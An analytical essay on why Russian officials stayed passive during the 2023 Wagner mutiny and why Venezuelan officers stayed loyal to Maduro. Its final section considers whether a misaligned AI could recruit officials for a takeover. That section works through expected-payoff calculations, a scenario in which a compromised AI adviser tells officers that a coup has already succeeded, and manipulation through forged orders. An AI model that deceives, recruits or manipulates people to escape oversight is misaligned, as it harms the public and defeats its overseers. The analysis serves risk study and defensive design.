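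The channel broadcast statements from more officials as the outcome became clearer, but this does not show that the officials were hedging, because producers chose when to broadcast each statement. Kadyrov and the heads of Donetsk and Luhansk had all declared support for Putin before noon, hours before the channel added them to its coverage. Goode considered a split in the elite as an explanation but thought it more likely that the producers wanted Putin to look like the only competent leader in the country.

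Officials' posts on Telegram and the social network VKontakte would be a better source, because they are timestamped. A researcher could compare the wording of posts from before Putin's address, from the hours when the column was still advancing, and from after it turned back. But the posts would show only what officials were willing to say in public.

### The pro-war commentators

Pro-war bloggers had more freedom than governors, and many had praised Wagner for months. DFRLab's *How Russian pro-war Telegram channels addressed the Wagner mutiny* reviews twenty of their channels, each with between about 25,000 and more than 900,000 subscribers. Eight opposed Wagner throughout the week of 23–29 June, four appealed for unity, one supported Wagner, and seven wavered.

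But few of the seven channels moved towards Prigozhin. DFRLab labelled each channel's position before, during and after the mutiny, except for one that it labelled only before and after. It labelled none of them pro-Wagner during the march. Two were against Wagner or Prigozhin both before and during the mutiny, and softened or turned on the ministry only afterwards. Others were confused or disbelieving. The soldiers of a Donetsk regiment who ran one channel reasoned on Friday that the story had to be rubbish because their own unit was completely quiet. The people running another thought that Prigozhin's voice was a deepfake.

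The review counts one pro-Wagner channel, but its descriptions label three that way. Its stated rule was to include channels whose names refer to Wagner, Prigozhin or the letter Z, a pro-war symbol, but several of the channels it describes have names that don't. Twenty hand-picked channels also don't represent all of Telegram. Still, the people who ran them could have backed Prigozhin at less risk than a general could, and most did not.

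Re: Russia's *INFORMATION UPRISING* (2023) reaches a different conclusion, that Telegram as a whole remained pro-Prigozhin. It cites a survey in which 59 per cent of people who read Telegram channels thought his criticism of the military leadership was justified. But only 32 per cent of these readers trusted him and 48 per cent did not, so many of them agreed with his complaints without trusting him. He did attract great interest. His press service's channel drew over 52 million views on 24 June and gained more than 870,000 subscribers that week.

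Gigitashvili (2023), in *Prigozhin-owned media outlets experienced narrative whiplash during and after Wagner mutiny*, found that even Prigozhin's own media group reported his statements only until 24 June. Afterwards its outlets continued to portray Putin favourably but almost entirely stopped covering the mutiny.

### What ordinary Russians told pollsters

The survey that Re: Russia cited was a regular monthly poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, which interviewed about 1,600 people door to door over six days, including that weekend. Putin's approval was 82 per cent before the mutiny, 79 per cent on the day and 82 per cent afterwards, according to Meduza's *Poll reveals Prigozhin’s approval rating slashed in half in aftermath of insurrection* (2023). If the interviews were spread evenly, about 270 people answered that day. The margin of error would then be nearly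 5 points, so the dip may have been chance. Prigozhin's approval fell much further, from 58 to 29 per cent, and Shoigu's fell from 60 to 48.

Levada then telephoned 1,006 randomly chosen adults between 28 June and 1 July (margin of error about 3 points). Levada Center's *The June 23-24 mutiny in the perception of Russians* reports that 46 per cent thought Prigozhin's criticism of the Defence Ministry was justified, but only 22 per cent trusted him and 50 per cent did not. In *What Mark Did Yevgeny Prigozhin’s “Mutiny” Leave on Public Opinion?*, Volkov treats the 22 per cent as a further fall in Prigozhin's approval, but the telephone survey asked about trust, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

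A separate poll gives some support to Levada's finding about Putin. *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?* (2024) finds no significant change in support for him in the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed 893 Russians in the month before the mutiny and 1,124 in the five weeks from 23 June. But regional politicians told Meduza that internal Kremlin reports, which nobody has published, showed trust in Putin down by 9 to 14 per cent.

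All these surveys took place in a country that punishes criticism of the war. More than 30 per cent of Levada's telephone respondents were undecided about the events or would not give an opinion, so sympathy for Prigozhin may have been higher than it appears, as Re: Russia (2023) pointed out. The surveys also did not sample ministers or generals. Volkov noticed doubts about the government's authority among managers and entrepreneurs, and inferred that part of the elite must have felt the same. That is a reasonable guess, but people who doubted Putin's strength did not necessarily want Prigozhin to win.

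### Four explanations for the passivity

Many officials shared Prigozhin's complaints, and some may have stood aside because they secretly sympathised with him. Before the mutiny, a senior official who knew Putin well told Rustamova and Tovkaylo that Prigozhin was "right in many ways" about the army. Another source said that agreeing with him was not sympathy, because "he's still a bandit". After the march, their contacts were angry mostly that nobody had stopped him, and one said the state should have destroyed the column on the road from Rostov. Condemning Prigozhin was safe by then, but they also criticised Putin and the security forces, which was riskier. There is less evidence about soldiers' sympathies. Komin argued that some officers passed over for promotion silently supported Wagner. Prigozhin claimed that pilots had refused orders to attack, but he had a strong motive to say so.

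Hedging better explains the guarded statements and some of the flights abroad. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya 2023) describes the military and the bureaucracy as passive and averse to risk, like most citizens, who waited to see what would happen. But many governors declared for Putin while the column was still driving north. If hedging were the full explanation, most governors would have kept quiet until evening. One reason they spoke early may be that doing so carried little risk. Prigozhin had not asked for Putin's removal, so a governor could support the president and still hope to get on with a new defence minister. Keeping quiet also stopped being safe once the Kremlin had telephoned.

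A lack of orders explains more of what the troops did. A person close to the leadership of a region near Moscow said that the army and the National Guard there did nothing until civilian officials asked them to act. They then put extra guards on prisons and weapons depots. "There was no plan at all, although there were people in the units," he said. This is one anonymous account from the civilian side, and it makes the civilian officials look good. But if it is accurate, the troops acted as soon as someone gave them a task, with no change in their sympathies or weapons.

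According to Lassila and Zavadskaya, few officials acted without being asked because those in Putin's system risk their posts by taking the initiative, and because coup-proofing has left the security services slow to work together. The authorities had time to prepare. Viktor Zolotov, the commander of the National Guard, said three days after the march that they had known of leaks from Prigozhin's camp about a rebellion planned for 22–25 June. Yet OSW found that nobody had drawn up a plan to arrest Prigozhin. Lukashenko said that he and Putin had thought the quarrel would "just go away on its own".

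The explanation does not explain why senior people gave so few orders. They may have been confused or avoiding commitment to either side, and a garrison would have looked equally idle in both cases.

The state may also have had too few forces available, with much of the army in Ukraine. It relied on aircraft to attack the column and brought Chechen troops from Donetsk. The administrator of one large pro-war channel, who says he is an army officer, argued that the ministry would have stopped the mutiny if it could have. A shortage of troops would explain why a small garrison did not fight tanks, but not why ministers and governors far from the road said nothing, since they could have published a statement without any troops.

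A garrison commander who stayed silent may have lacked orders, been hedging, had too few men or been a sympathiser, and his silence alone isn't enough to show which, because each explanation predicts it. Suppose an observer gives each explanation a 25 per cent chance, and each would make the commander do nothing nine times out of ten. After watching him do nothing, the observer would still give each one 25 per cent. Now suppose the commander receives a clear order and obeys it within the hour. If that is 90 per cent likely when he had merely lacked orders, 40 per cent if he was hedging, 30 per cent if he had too few men and 20 per cent if he was a sympathiser, the probability that he had merely lacked orders rises to 50 per cent. The probability of hedging falls to 22 per cent, of too few men to 17 and of sympathy to 11.

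The best evidence of why commanders did not act would be records of when orders arrived and what each unit did next. If sympathy mattered, commanders with ties to Wagner would have been slower to act than others with the same orders and similar forces. If commanders were hedging, they would have become more obedient as the column's prospects worsened. The Russian state presumably holds such records and has not released them. The public evidence suggests that most of the troops' inaction was probably due to a lack of orders, and that some officials' guarded wording was probably due to hedging. It gives the least support to sympathy with Prigozhin himself as an explanation.

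### An open road and no allies

By Saturday afternoon, Prigozhin needed more than the inaction that had let him drive north. He needed people with authority in Moscow to press Putin to accept his demands, or commanders near the capital to let him through or join him. The officials who had not blocked his route did not side with him either. An officer who had let the column pass at dawn because he had no orders to stop it was no help to Prigozhin once those orders came.

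Officials used to waiting for instructions rarely organise a conspiracy, which protects Putin in ordinary times. But once armed men are moving, they gain ground while everyone else waits, and governors' videos do not slow them. Lassila and Zavadskaya contrast this passivity with Turkey in 2016, where President Erdoğan quickly brought supporters into the streets against the coup. Putin had spent years keeping his supporters out of politics, and nobody came out for him on 24 June.

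### August 1991

Officials had also stalled in August 1991, when the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior figures detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. These challengers already controlled the normal chain of command, so officers could not claim they had no orders, but many stalled anyway. Some commanders avoided committing their men, members of a KGB special forces unit were unwilling to storm the parliament where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and many regional leaders waited to see who would win.

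Stalling by officers hurt the plotters of 1991 much sooner than it hurt Prigozhin. The plotters depended on other people's soldiers to attack the parliament, so each officer who delayed weakened them. Prigozhin brought fighters who had already shown that they would shoot, so officers' delays hurt him little until he neared the Oka. The Soviet crisis also lasted three days, which gave officers time to see that others were holding back too. On the third day the defence minister ordered the tanks out of Moscow.

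## What happened later to those who moved and those who stayed

Wagner's column turned back before most Russian officials had to choose a side. Putin then had to decide what to do with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had led it, and the many people who had let it through.

### Russia after the mutiny

Two months after the mutiny, on 23 August 2023, an explosion brought down Prigozhin's private jet between Moscow and St Petersburg, killing all ten people on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Lassila and Zavadskaya treat the crash as a deliberate killing, and think the mutiny had damaged Putin's image too badly for him to carry on as if nothing had happened. The Kremlin denied ordering it, and no public investigation has established who did. There was no mass prosecution of ordinary Wagner fighters, many of whom signed contracts with the defence ministry or moved to Belarus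 or Africa. But Prigozhin's death gives the leader of any future mutiny less reason to turn back in return for a promise.

Surovikin publicly asked Wagner's men to stop, but he still lost command of the Aerospace Forces the week Prigozhin died. The British Ministry of Defence, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Desperate Putin Forced to Drag Back Exiled ‘General Armageddon’*, noted that nobody had publicly confirmed reports of his arrest and that Moscow had never announced his resignation. By May 2025 he was reportedly heading a group of military specialists at the Russian embassy in Algeria.

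In October 2026 several outlets reported that General Surovikin was back in Moscow. Lenta.ru's *Стали известны детали возвращения генерала Суровикина в Москву* (2026), The Daily Beast and Watson's *Le «cannibale de Poutine» serait de retour* all rely on a single source, the Russian military commentator Viktor Baranets, so they amount to one report. Watson adds that neither the Kremlin nor the ministry had confirmed a new post for Surovikin.

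Other officers came under suspicion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2023, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had detained at least 13 senior officers for questioning and had suspended or dismissed about 15. Alekseyev, who had told Prigozhin "You can have them", was reportedly one of those questioned, but he kept the post of first deputy head of military intelligence, which he has held since 2011. RT's *Генерал Алексеев рассказал о лечении после покушения* (2026) still gives him that title in October 2026. A gunman shot him several times in a Moscow apartment building in February 2026, but he survived. Mediafax's *Suspectul în cazul împușcării unui general rus a fost reținut în Dubai* reports that Russia blamed Ukraine, which did not reply to a request for comment.

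Among civilians, it is hard to link what a man did on 24 June to what happened to him afterwards. Dyumin, the governor who made no statement, became a presidential aide in May 2024 and then secretary of the State Council. Manturov, whose jet left for Turkey on the day of the mutiny, became first deputy prime minister, also in May 2024. Starovoit of Kursk, who condemned the mutiny forcefully, became transport minister. Putin dismissed him in July 2025, as investigators looked into money for border defences in Kursk, and he died the same day in an apparent suicide. Kuyvashev of Sverdlovsk, Prigozhin's old enemy, lost his governorship in 2025.

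Shoigu and Gerasimov, whom Prigozhin had wanted to remove, both outlasted him. Shoigu moved from the Defence Ministry to the Security Council in May 2024 and was still its secretary on 9 November 2026, according to Interfax's *В Москве отметили неготовность Киева обсуждать решения, которые принесли бы долгосрочный мир*. Gerasimov turned 71 in 2026 and remained chief of the general staff. 15min's *Rusijoje jau sklando gandai* collects rumours about his successor. Near the end of the year, the Ukrainian commentator Kovalenko (2026) predicted in *Конец карьеры Герасимова* that Gerasimov would soon become a scapegoat for the war. This is a guess, but it implies that Gerasimov still had the job.

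Shoigu's subordinates were less fortunate. A court jailed his former deputy Timur Ivanov for corruption in 2025, and in July 2026 an appeal judge rejected his request to fight in Ukraine instead, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Court Rejects Jailed Former Deputy Defense Minister’s Bid to Fight* (2026). Yehor Checherynda, a Ukrainian major interviewed in 24 Kanal's *Залишилася третина генералів Шойгу*, listed five senior men from Shoigu's time, including Ivanov, with sentences of between seven and thirteen years. He estimated that barely a third of Shoigu's team still worked at the ministry, though an estimate from an enemy officer needs caution. Lassila and Zavadskaya wrote in 2023 that nobody looks into a Russian official's hidden assets while his loyalty seems credible. But nobody has accused Shoigu's deputies of siding with Prigozhin, so loyalty during the mutiny evidently did not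 protect them for long after their patron left the ministry.

The Russian state does not appear to have punished people for sitting out the mutiny. No governor is known to have lost his post for speaking late, and no garrison commander has faced a public trial for letting the column through. The officers who were punished mostly had ties to Wagner, and most were punished without publicity. The authorities were harsher with open critics. In July 2023 they arrested Igor Girkin, a nationalist who had attacked Putin over the conduct of the war but had taken no part in the mutiny. The treatment of those who sat out is close to the case in the payoff model where waiting carries no penalty, so an officer joins early only if he is almost certain that the challenger will win. Putin may have had little choice, since so many people had done nothing that punishing them all would have left an army at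 war without commanders.

### Venezuelans who had broken with Maduro

In Venezuela, the men who stayed kept their positions for years. Padrino López remained defence minister until March 2026. Moreno presided over the Supreme Tribunal until 2022 and then stayed on as a judge. Hernández Dala, the third man Bolton had named, ran military counter-intelligence until 2024. Cristopher Figuera, who had changed sides, remained in exile.

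In December 2022 the opposition's own deputies voted to end Guaidó's interim government, and he left for the United States the following April. He had promised to restore defectors' ranks, but after the vote there was no longer even a nominal government to do this for the officers Maduro had expelled in 2019.

Two retired generals who had turned against Maduro ended up in American prisons. Spain extradited Hugo Carvajal in July 2023, and in June 2025 he pleaded guilty in New York to drug trafficking and narcoterrorism. Cliver Alcalá had opposed Maduro for years and helped organise deserters in Colombia. He surrendered to American agents after the indictments of March 2020, and a New York judge sentenced him in 2024 to more than 21 years for helping Colombian guerrillas. The cases against both men were serious, but a general in Caracas with a similar record could see that he was safer from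 American prosecutors in a government post than in exile.

Some of the deserters joined Operation Gideon, an armed raid in May 2020. About 60 men, most of them Venezuelan, set out from Colombia in two boats to seize Maduro. Two former American special forces soldiers went with them. Jordan Goudreau, whose small Florida security company organised the raid, had signed a contract in 2019 with Guaidó's representatives, who said they later dropped the plan. The plotters had little chance of surprising the government, because Cabello, one of the most powerful men in Maduro's party, had discussed the plot on television in March, and the Associated Press had published an account of it two days before the first boat landed. No garrison joined the raid, and security forces killed several of the men near Caracas and captured most of the others.

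Antonio Sequea, a National Guard captain who had stood with Guaidó on 30 April 2019, was one of the leaders of the raid and went to prison. His case suggests how few options an early defector had a year later. He had no command or income and could not go home, so a very poor plan may have seemed better to him than waiting in Colombia. The raid also made defection look worse to the officers who had stayed, because the best-known attempt by defectors to return ended within two days.

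### Rewards and recruiters in 2025

Independent observers and published tallies suggest that the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, won Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024. After the vote, he and the opposition leader María Corina Machado wrote an open letter asking soldiers and police to respect the result and offering guarantees to those who did their constitutional duty. No unit answered, and prosecutors opened an investigation into both of them. González went into exile in Spain that September.

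In August 2025 the United States doubled its reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest to $50 million. It also offered $15 million for Padrino López and $25 million for Cabello, by then interior minister. Unlike the 2019 amnesty, these rewards did not depend on other officers joining in or a new government taking office.

The best-documented attempt to use such an incentive failed. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Edwin López, an American federal agent, had met Maduro's pilot, General Bitner Villegas, in the Dominican Republic in 2024. López asked Villegas to fly Maduro to a place where the Americans could arrest him, and promised to make the pilot very rich. Villegas gave López a telephone number but did not say whether he would do it. López messaged him for more than a year, and sent him the announcement of the $50 million reward, until Villegas refused with an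 insult. After opponents of Maduro hinted online that the pilot had been in contact with the Americans, Villegas appeared on television beside Cabello, who praised his loyalty.

López's plan would have avoided the coordination problem, since one man can divert an aircraft. But Villegas's family would still have been in danger if he failed, and he would have had to trust López to pay him afterwards. He may also simply have been loyal. The account doesn't show which of these motives led him to refuse, and it comes mainly from López, whose offer he rejected.

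Secret approaches may have worked better with someone else. The *New York Times* reported after Maduro's capture that a CIA source inside the Venezuelan government had helped to track his movements. If that is correct, somebody close to Maduro accepted the risk of helping Washington. Informers can stay in their posts, so a lack of open defections does not show that every official is loyal.

### The capture of Maduro as a test

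American aircraft began bombing targets around Caracas at about two in the morning on 3 January 2026. Troops then seized Maduro and his wife at a fortified compound and flew them out to face trial in New York. Some of his guards fought, and Venezuelan officials counted at least 23 dead on their own side, not counting the Cubans. eju.tv's *La purga silenciosa en la Fuerza Armada de Venezuela* (2026), a reprint of an article by the Venezuelan journalist Sebastiana Barráez, reports that the air force did not respond, although the air defence command had seven brigades. This is poor evidence that its officers had turned against Maduro, because the Americans had bombed the air defences to keep them from responding.

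After Maduro was removed, the commanders backed his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, which suggests that they had not stayed mainly out of personal loyalty to him or fear of him in particular. González, who had a strong claim to have won the 2024 election, called on them from Spain to honour the vote, but that night the Supreme Tribunal ordered Rodríguez to take over as acting president. The next day Padrino López announced that the armed forces recognised her, and she took the oath on 5 January.

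The plotters of 2019 had wanted nearly this sequence, a court ruling followed by a declaration from the defence minister. It worked within two days because nobody had to move first against a sitting government. Each commander could expect the others to obey the next person in line, and to expect the same of him. As in the game Singh used, an officer who preferred González still did best to follow Rodríguez if he was fairly sure that his colleagues would, and on 4 January he had little reason to doubt it. González was in Madrid and could not send an order through the chain of command.

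After Maduro was removed, his officers followed the next person the existing hierarchy recognised, not the challenger. This suggests that much of what held the armed forces together in 2019 had never depended on him.

Other explanations predict the same choice. Rodríguez was also the candidate most likely to leave the generals' businesses alone and keep them out of court, and she had the stronger foreign power on her side. On the day of the raid, Trump said that Machado lacked the support and respect to lead the country, and that his government was dealing with Rodríguez. An officer who cared only about backing the winner would have chosen her too. It would have been a better test of obedience to the hierarchy if Washington had recognised González and Rodríguez had refused to give way, but that did not happen.

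### Reports of earlier contacts

Some of those who took over had reportedly been talking to the American government before the raid. The *Miami Herald* reported in October 2025 that Rodríguez and her brother Jorge, the president of the National Assembly, had sent proposals through intermediaries in Qatar for Maduro to go and much of his government to stay. She publicly denied it. After the raid, the *Guardian* reported that the siblings had let American officials know beforehand that they would cooperate once Maduro was gone, though they had not agreed to help remove him. Reuters reported that American officials had also been in touch with Cabello for months.

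All three reports rest mainly on unnamed sources. American officials had a reason to suggest that they had planned the succession, and Maduro's enemies in exile had a reason to make his colleagues look treacherous. But the reports agree in outline, and the United States was ready to work with Rodríguez from the first day, so some earlier contact is likely. A plot is much less likely. As in 2019, an insider had little to lose by sounding helpful, and the siblings' reported offer required them to do nothing until somebody else had removed Maduro. If the *Guardian* is right, they were privately waiting for the Americans to act.

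The contacts also explain little about lower-ranking commanders. A general at a regional headquarters could obey a court ruling and his own minister without knowing about Qatar.

### The loyal commanders under a new president

Rodríguez kept Padrino López as minister for ten weeks. NTN24's *Padrino López, fugitivo de la justicia de EE. UU* (2026) dates her announcement of his departure to 18 March 2026, although Barráez dates his successor's arrival to the 28th. The new minister was General Gustavo González López, who had taken over Cristopher Figuera's intelligence service on the night of 30 April 2019. Caracas Chronicles' *The End of the Padrino López Era* argues that she wanted someone she trusted more, and was not punishing Padrino López for failing to defend the country. She had put González López in charge of military counter-intelligence and the presidential guard just after the raid,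 which supports this reading.

Padrino López was demoted only slightly, becoming agriculture minister in April. He has since welcomed energy agreements with the United States as good for farmers. The American indictment, the sanctions and the $15 million reward remained in force.

Many other commanders lost their posts. In July, Rodríguez retired 110 generals and admirals: 42 from the army, 30 from the National Guard, 20 from the navy and 18 from the air force. They included the former air force commander and the general in charge of air defence on 3 January. Barráez calls this a silent purge but notes that the men had reached the end of their 33 years of service, so some would have retired under any president. That month Rodríguez also replaced the head of the operational command, whom she had appointed only in March, with the army's commander, according to La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia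 cambios en el alto mando militar* (2026).

Turnover in the regions was much greater. Barráez (2026), in *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela*, found that only one of 29 chiefs of territorial defence zones still held his post from before the raid. Some of the other 28 may have moved to better jobs, and Venezuelan presidents usually announce new commands in the middle of the year. Even so, a zone commander who had obeyed every order in January was unlikely to keep his post until August.

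Having served Maduro did not prevent promotion. In September a UN mission linked at least 12 people in Rodríguez's government, including Cabello and Padrino López, to human rights violations and crimes against humanity, according to La Verdad's *Misión ONU* (2026). Cabello was still interior minister on 19 November, when he and González López attended a meeting described in Caraota Digital's *Lo que dijo Delcy Rodríguez sobre acuerdo militar con EEUU* (2026). On 3 December Rodríguez gave replicas of Simón Bolívar's sword to 84 newly promoted brigadier generals and rear admirals, according to 2001online's *Delcy Rodríguez encabeza acto con 84 generales y almirantes ascendidos*.

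By then the armed forces were working with the United States, which had seized their commander-in-chief. On 18 November the two governments resumed the military cooperation that Chávez had broken off in 2005. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised joint training, shared intelligence and equipment, and said his presence in Caracas would have been "unimaginable" a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Delcy Rodríguez anunció la creación del comando de sistemas no tripulados* (2026). Nine days after the agreement, a new drone command went to a major general who had held important posts under Maduro and publicly backed Cabello in June, according to NTN24's *Delcy Rodríguez arma al régimen con drones equipados con IA*.

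The purges show that the rewards an incumbent offers may not outlast him. Maduro had rewarded his commanders with posts and businesses that only he could guarantee. Once he was gone, his successor had no particular obligation to them and good reason to appoint people who owed their careers to her. Officers had doubted whether Guaidó would keep his promises if he won, but Maduro's promises also became unreliable once he lost power.

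### Did loyalty pay?

For the men at the top, staying loyal turned out better than changing sides. Padrino López remained defence minister for nearly seven more years after April 2019 and then got another ministry. Over the same period, Cristopher Figuera lived in exile, Sequea went to a Venezuelan prison and Carvajal went to an American one. Even with a reward offered for his arrest, Padrino López was better off than any of them in freedom and income.

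It is less clear whether mid-ranking officers benefited from staying loyal. They stayed poor, and their seniors' loyalty blocked their advancement. Barráez notes that twelve graduating classes from the military academies went by without producing a defence minister while Padrino López held the post. Most of these officers probably did better than the guardsmen who crossed into Colombia, but nobody has followed the two groups well enough to compare them.

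None of this shows what officers expected in 2019. They may have stayed because they foresaw that Maduro would survive, or because they thought he might well fall but would not risk defecting first. The next seven years would have gone the same way for them in either case. The comparison also leaves out the rewards of a successful defection, because none succeeded. If Moreno had signed the ruling and Padrino López had read out his declaration, the defectors might have been running the country by May 2019, and the loyal generals might have been seeking asylum instead.

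A good choice can also turn out badly. If the officer in the payoff model with R=10, L=20 and C=100 had sound reasons to give Guaidó an 80 per cent chance, joining was worth 8−20, or −12, and staying loyal was worth −16, so he was right to join. He would still have lost everything one time in five. Someone who knew only that he had died in exile would wrongly call his decision reckless.

No one in April 2019 could have planned for a raid that removed Maduro and left his government in place. Trump had threatened an invasion, so an officer might well have thought about one, but he would more likely have expected it to bring the opposition to power and lead to his own prosecution.

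These outcomes can help explain choices made after them. By August 2025, when the reward for Maduro reached $50 million, any Venezuelan general could know that Carvajal had endorsed Guaidó and had recently pleaded guilty in New York. Russian officers who face another mutiny will know that Prigozhin died two months after he accepted a deal, and that Dyumin said nothing and was promoted.

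## Whether a misaligned AI would recruit officials more easily

There is no known case of an AI system recruiting officials for a takeover. A Russian general who faces another mutiny can look up what happened to Surovikin, and a Venezuelan general can look up what happened to Carvajal, but an official approached by a misaligned AI would have no such record to consult. Anyone judging the danger has to reason from human crises, such as those of 2019 and 2023, and from experiments in which people had very little at stake.

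### Why an AI might find helpers

An AI that seeks power but cannot yet take it alone might try to recruit officials, because they control access to weapons, public money and secure computer systems. If some officials expected the AI to win and to reward those who helped it, they might help it for the same reasons a colonel might have helped Guaidó.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that the first AI agents with goals of their own will be too weak to take over the world by force, so they will be more likely to look for alternatives. Making deals with people is an obvious one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that AI agents could learn to persuade and deceive from human behaviour or from training that rewards success. They also point out that some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity. Such a person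 would need no reward and might join even a hopeless cause. But these helpers would be secret, so unlike known defectors, they could not make it safer for cautious officials to follow.

In an online exchange about AI takeover, one participant argued that future AI systems would very likely be better than humans at rewarding those who had helped them, since humans coordinate badly and often fail to keep promises. The participant imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI and was no better organised than humanity. In that position, the participant thought, siding with the AI systems would offer a decent chance of a reward, while the aliens would probably fail to repay a favour even if individual aliens wanted to. The original question was whether one AI would side with later ones, but the person in this scenario faces a choice like that of an official deciding between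 a badly coordinated government and a capable challenger.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, replied that the argument proved more than its author intended. If AI systems can make promises that people believe, they can also trade with people under existing laws. They could sell their labour, own property, take management jobs and gradually gain influence, while humans retired in great wealth. He asked why anyone would expect this kind of cooperation only during a takeover. A third participant answered that, early on, nobody could easily tell an AI that wanted peaceful coexistence from one that wanted to rule, because both would make the same promises. Even a record of kept promises would be weak evidence if the AI had kept them while humans could still punish it for breaking them.

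The third participant's answer is stronger for an official who has to decide early. But Barnett's point matters for designing safeguards, because an AI that gained influence by lawful trade would not have to ask anybody to commit treason, and an official would therefore have nothing to refuse or report.

### What it would need people for

A sufficiently powerful AI might not need officials at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on soldiers to obey them and civil servants to carry out their decisions. The reluctance of soldiers and civil servants to follow illegal orders has been a check on rulers, and that check would disappear if AI systems loyal to one person replaced them. The AI systems would not need to replace all of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions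 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought's argument is about human leaders, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. It also applies to an AI acting for itself, but the AI's need for people would change over time. While humans still controlled the weapons and the data centres, the AI would need some of them to act for it, as Guaidó needed officers to act for him. Once it controlled enough machines, it would mostly need people to keep out of its way, which is what Prigozhin needed on the road north.

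Officials would be most useful to a misaligned AI when it was weakest, which is also when they would have the least reason to think it would win. Once it looked likely to win, it might have little use for them.

### Whether it would pay

Venezuelan officers doubted that a new government would keep its promises once it no longer needed their help. Guaidó would at least have needed an army and officers to run it. Forethought notes that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. An AI that had taken power for itself could do the same, so its human helpers could not count on remaining useful. They would also have little way to enforce the bargain. Under the American plan of March 2020, Venezuelan commanders would have stayed in charge of their troops during the transition, but an official who had helped an AI gain control of the armed forces would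 have given up that kind of protection.

The AI might try to make up for this by promising far more than any politician could. Suppose it promises a reward of 1,000, a hundred times the reward in the payoff model's first example, and the official sees one chance in ten of being paid if the AI wins. If it wins and does not pay him, he expects to lose 100, as much as a failed plotter loses. The promise is then worth 0.1×1,000 − 0.9×100, or 10. This equals the reward in the first example, where he was sure of being paid, so he still has to be 77 per cent confident that the AI will win. If he sees only one chance in twenty of being paid, the promise is worth −45, and he would not join even if he were certain that the AI would win.

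These figures assume that people who stayed loyal would lose only 20 under the AI. If an official expects to lose 100 even by staying loyal, his threshold falls to 48 per cent when he sees one chance in ten that the AI will keep its promise, and to 65 per cent when he sees one in twenty. An official who thinks the AI will treat nearly everyone terribly has more reason to join in the hope of being an exception. Warning officials that a takeover would be a catastrophe may therefore not deter them unless they also disbelieve the promise. An official who gives the promise no credence would have to be certain that the AI would win before joining was even as good as refusing.

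One reply is that an AI might reward its helpers as promised to protect its reputation. If it expected to bargain later with other officials, governments or AI systems, it could lose more by breaking a promise than by giving the reward. This is plausible while the AI still needs partners who can find out how it treated earlier ones and refuse to deal with it. After a complete takeover, no human could refuse. Several AI systems sharing power might punish each other for breaking promises, but it is unclear why they would care about promises made to people.

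*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the opposite case, in which humans pay an early misaligned AI to help make later ones safe. The humans would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests, and most of it would probably stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research thinks such offers would be more believable if humans had a record of keeping promises and paid immediately for behaviour they could verify at once. It treats doubts about whether humans would pay as the main obstacle, and says an AI has the same difficulty in promising not to attempt a takeover.

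An AI recruiting officials in secret would have few of these ways to earn trust. It could not cite deals it had kept without revealing them, and an official could not rely on an independent foundation to enforce a promise after the AI had taken control. Paying some money in advance would be more convincing than a promise, but it would be an ordinary bribe, which investigators already know how to look for.

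Redwood Research also allows that a misaligned AI might prefer to deal fairly, partly on principle. But an official could not easily check this. The AI would be misaligned because its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would be surprising if it had still turned out to be honest towards him. The commitment problem probably grows as the AI becomes more capable, because it would need its helpers less and they would have fewer ways to make it keep its promises.

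### How a hidden AI could look like the winner

Singh advised plotters to make their victory look settled. A hidden AI could not easily do this, because any public display of strength would warn the people able to shut it down. It could tell an official in private that others had already agreed to help, but the official would have only its word for this, as he would with any plotter who approached people separately.

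The obstacle would be smaller if many officers relied on the same AI system for advice. Forethought describes an invented case in which a group of senior officers hack the system that most of their colleagues use and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody in the military seriously resists. Officers who knew that their colleagues used the same system would expect them to have received the same message, so the message could create common knowledge much as a radio broadcast does. A misaligned AI that was itself the adviser could send such a message without hacking the system.

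Erdoğan's telephone broadcast during the Turkish coup of 2016 suggests that keeping a second channel open is a defence. An officer who can call his superior on a separate line, or consult an AI adviser from another company, can discover that the supposed victory has not happened. Forethought recommends that armed forces use several independent AI suppliers, mainly to make hidden loyalties less dangerous. This would also give officers a second source to check.

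An AI might also get an official's help without telling him whom he was helping. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. An official who obeys a forged order has not defected, since he does not know that he is helping the challenger. He has also never been offered a reward, so his doubts about the AI's promises will not protect him. He needs a reliable way to find out who gave the order.

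### The risk of being reported

An AI that asks an official for help gives him something to report. Suppose it approaches officials one at a time, each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, and a quarter of those who refuse report it. The AI then has a 31 per cent chance of recruiting one official before the first report, and about a 3 per cent chance of recruiting three.

If better persuasion doubles the share who agree, to 20 per cent, the chance of recruiting one person before the first report rises to 50 per cent, and of recruiting three to about 12 per cent. But if the share of those refusing who report the approach also doubles, to half, these chances fall to 33 per cent and just under 4 per cent. In this example, doubling the reporting rate almost cancels out doubling the AI's success at persuasion. The calculation assumes that the authorities believe the first report and can stop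 the AI, and neither is certain.

Officials might report an AI more readily than a colleague. A Venezuelan major who reported a classmate to the DGCIM could expect its agents to torture the classmate, whereas reporting an AI would harm nobody he knew. But he might worry about looking foolish, or that investigators would ask why the AI had picked him. If he had used it for years, he might also not want them to read what he had told it.

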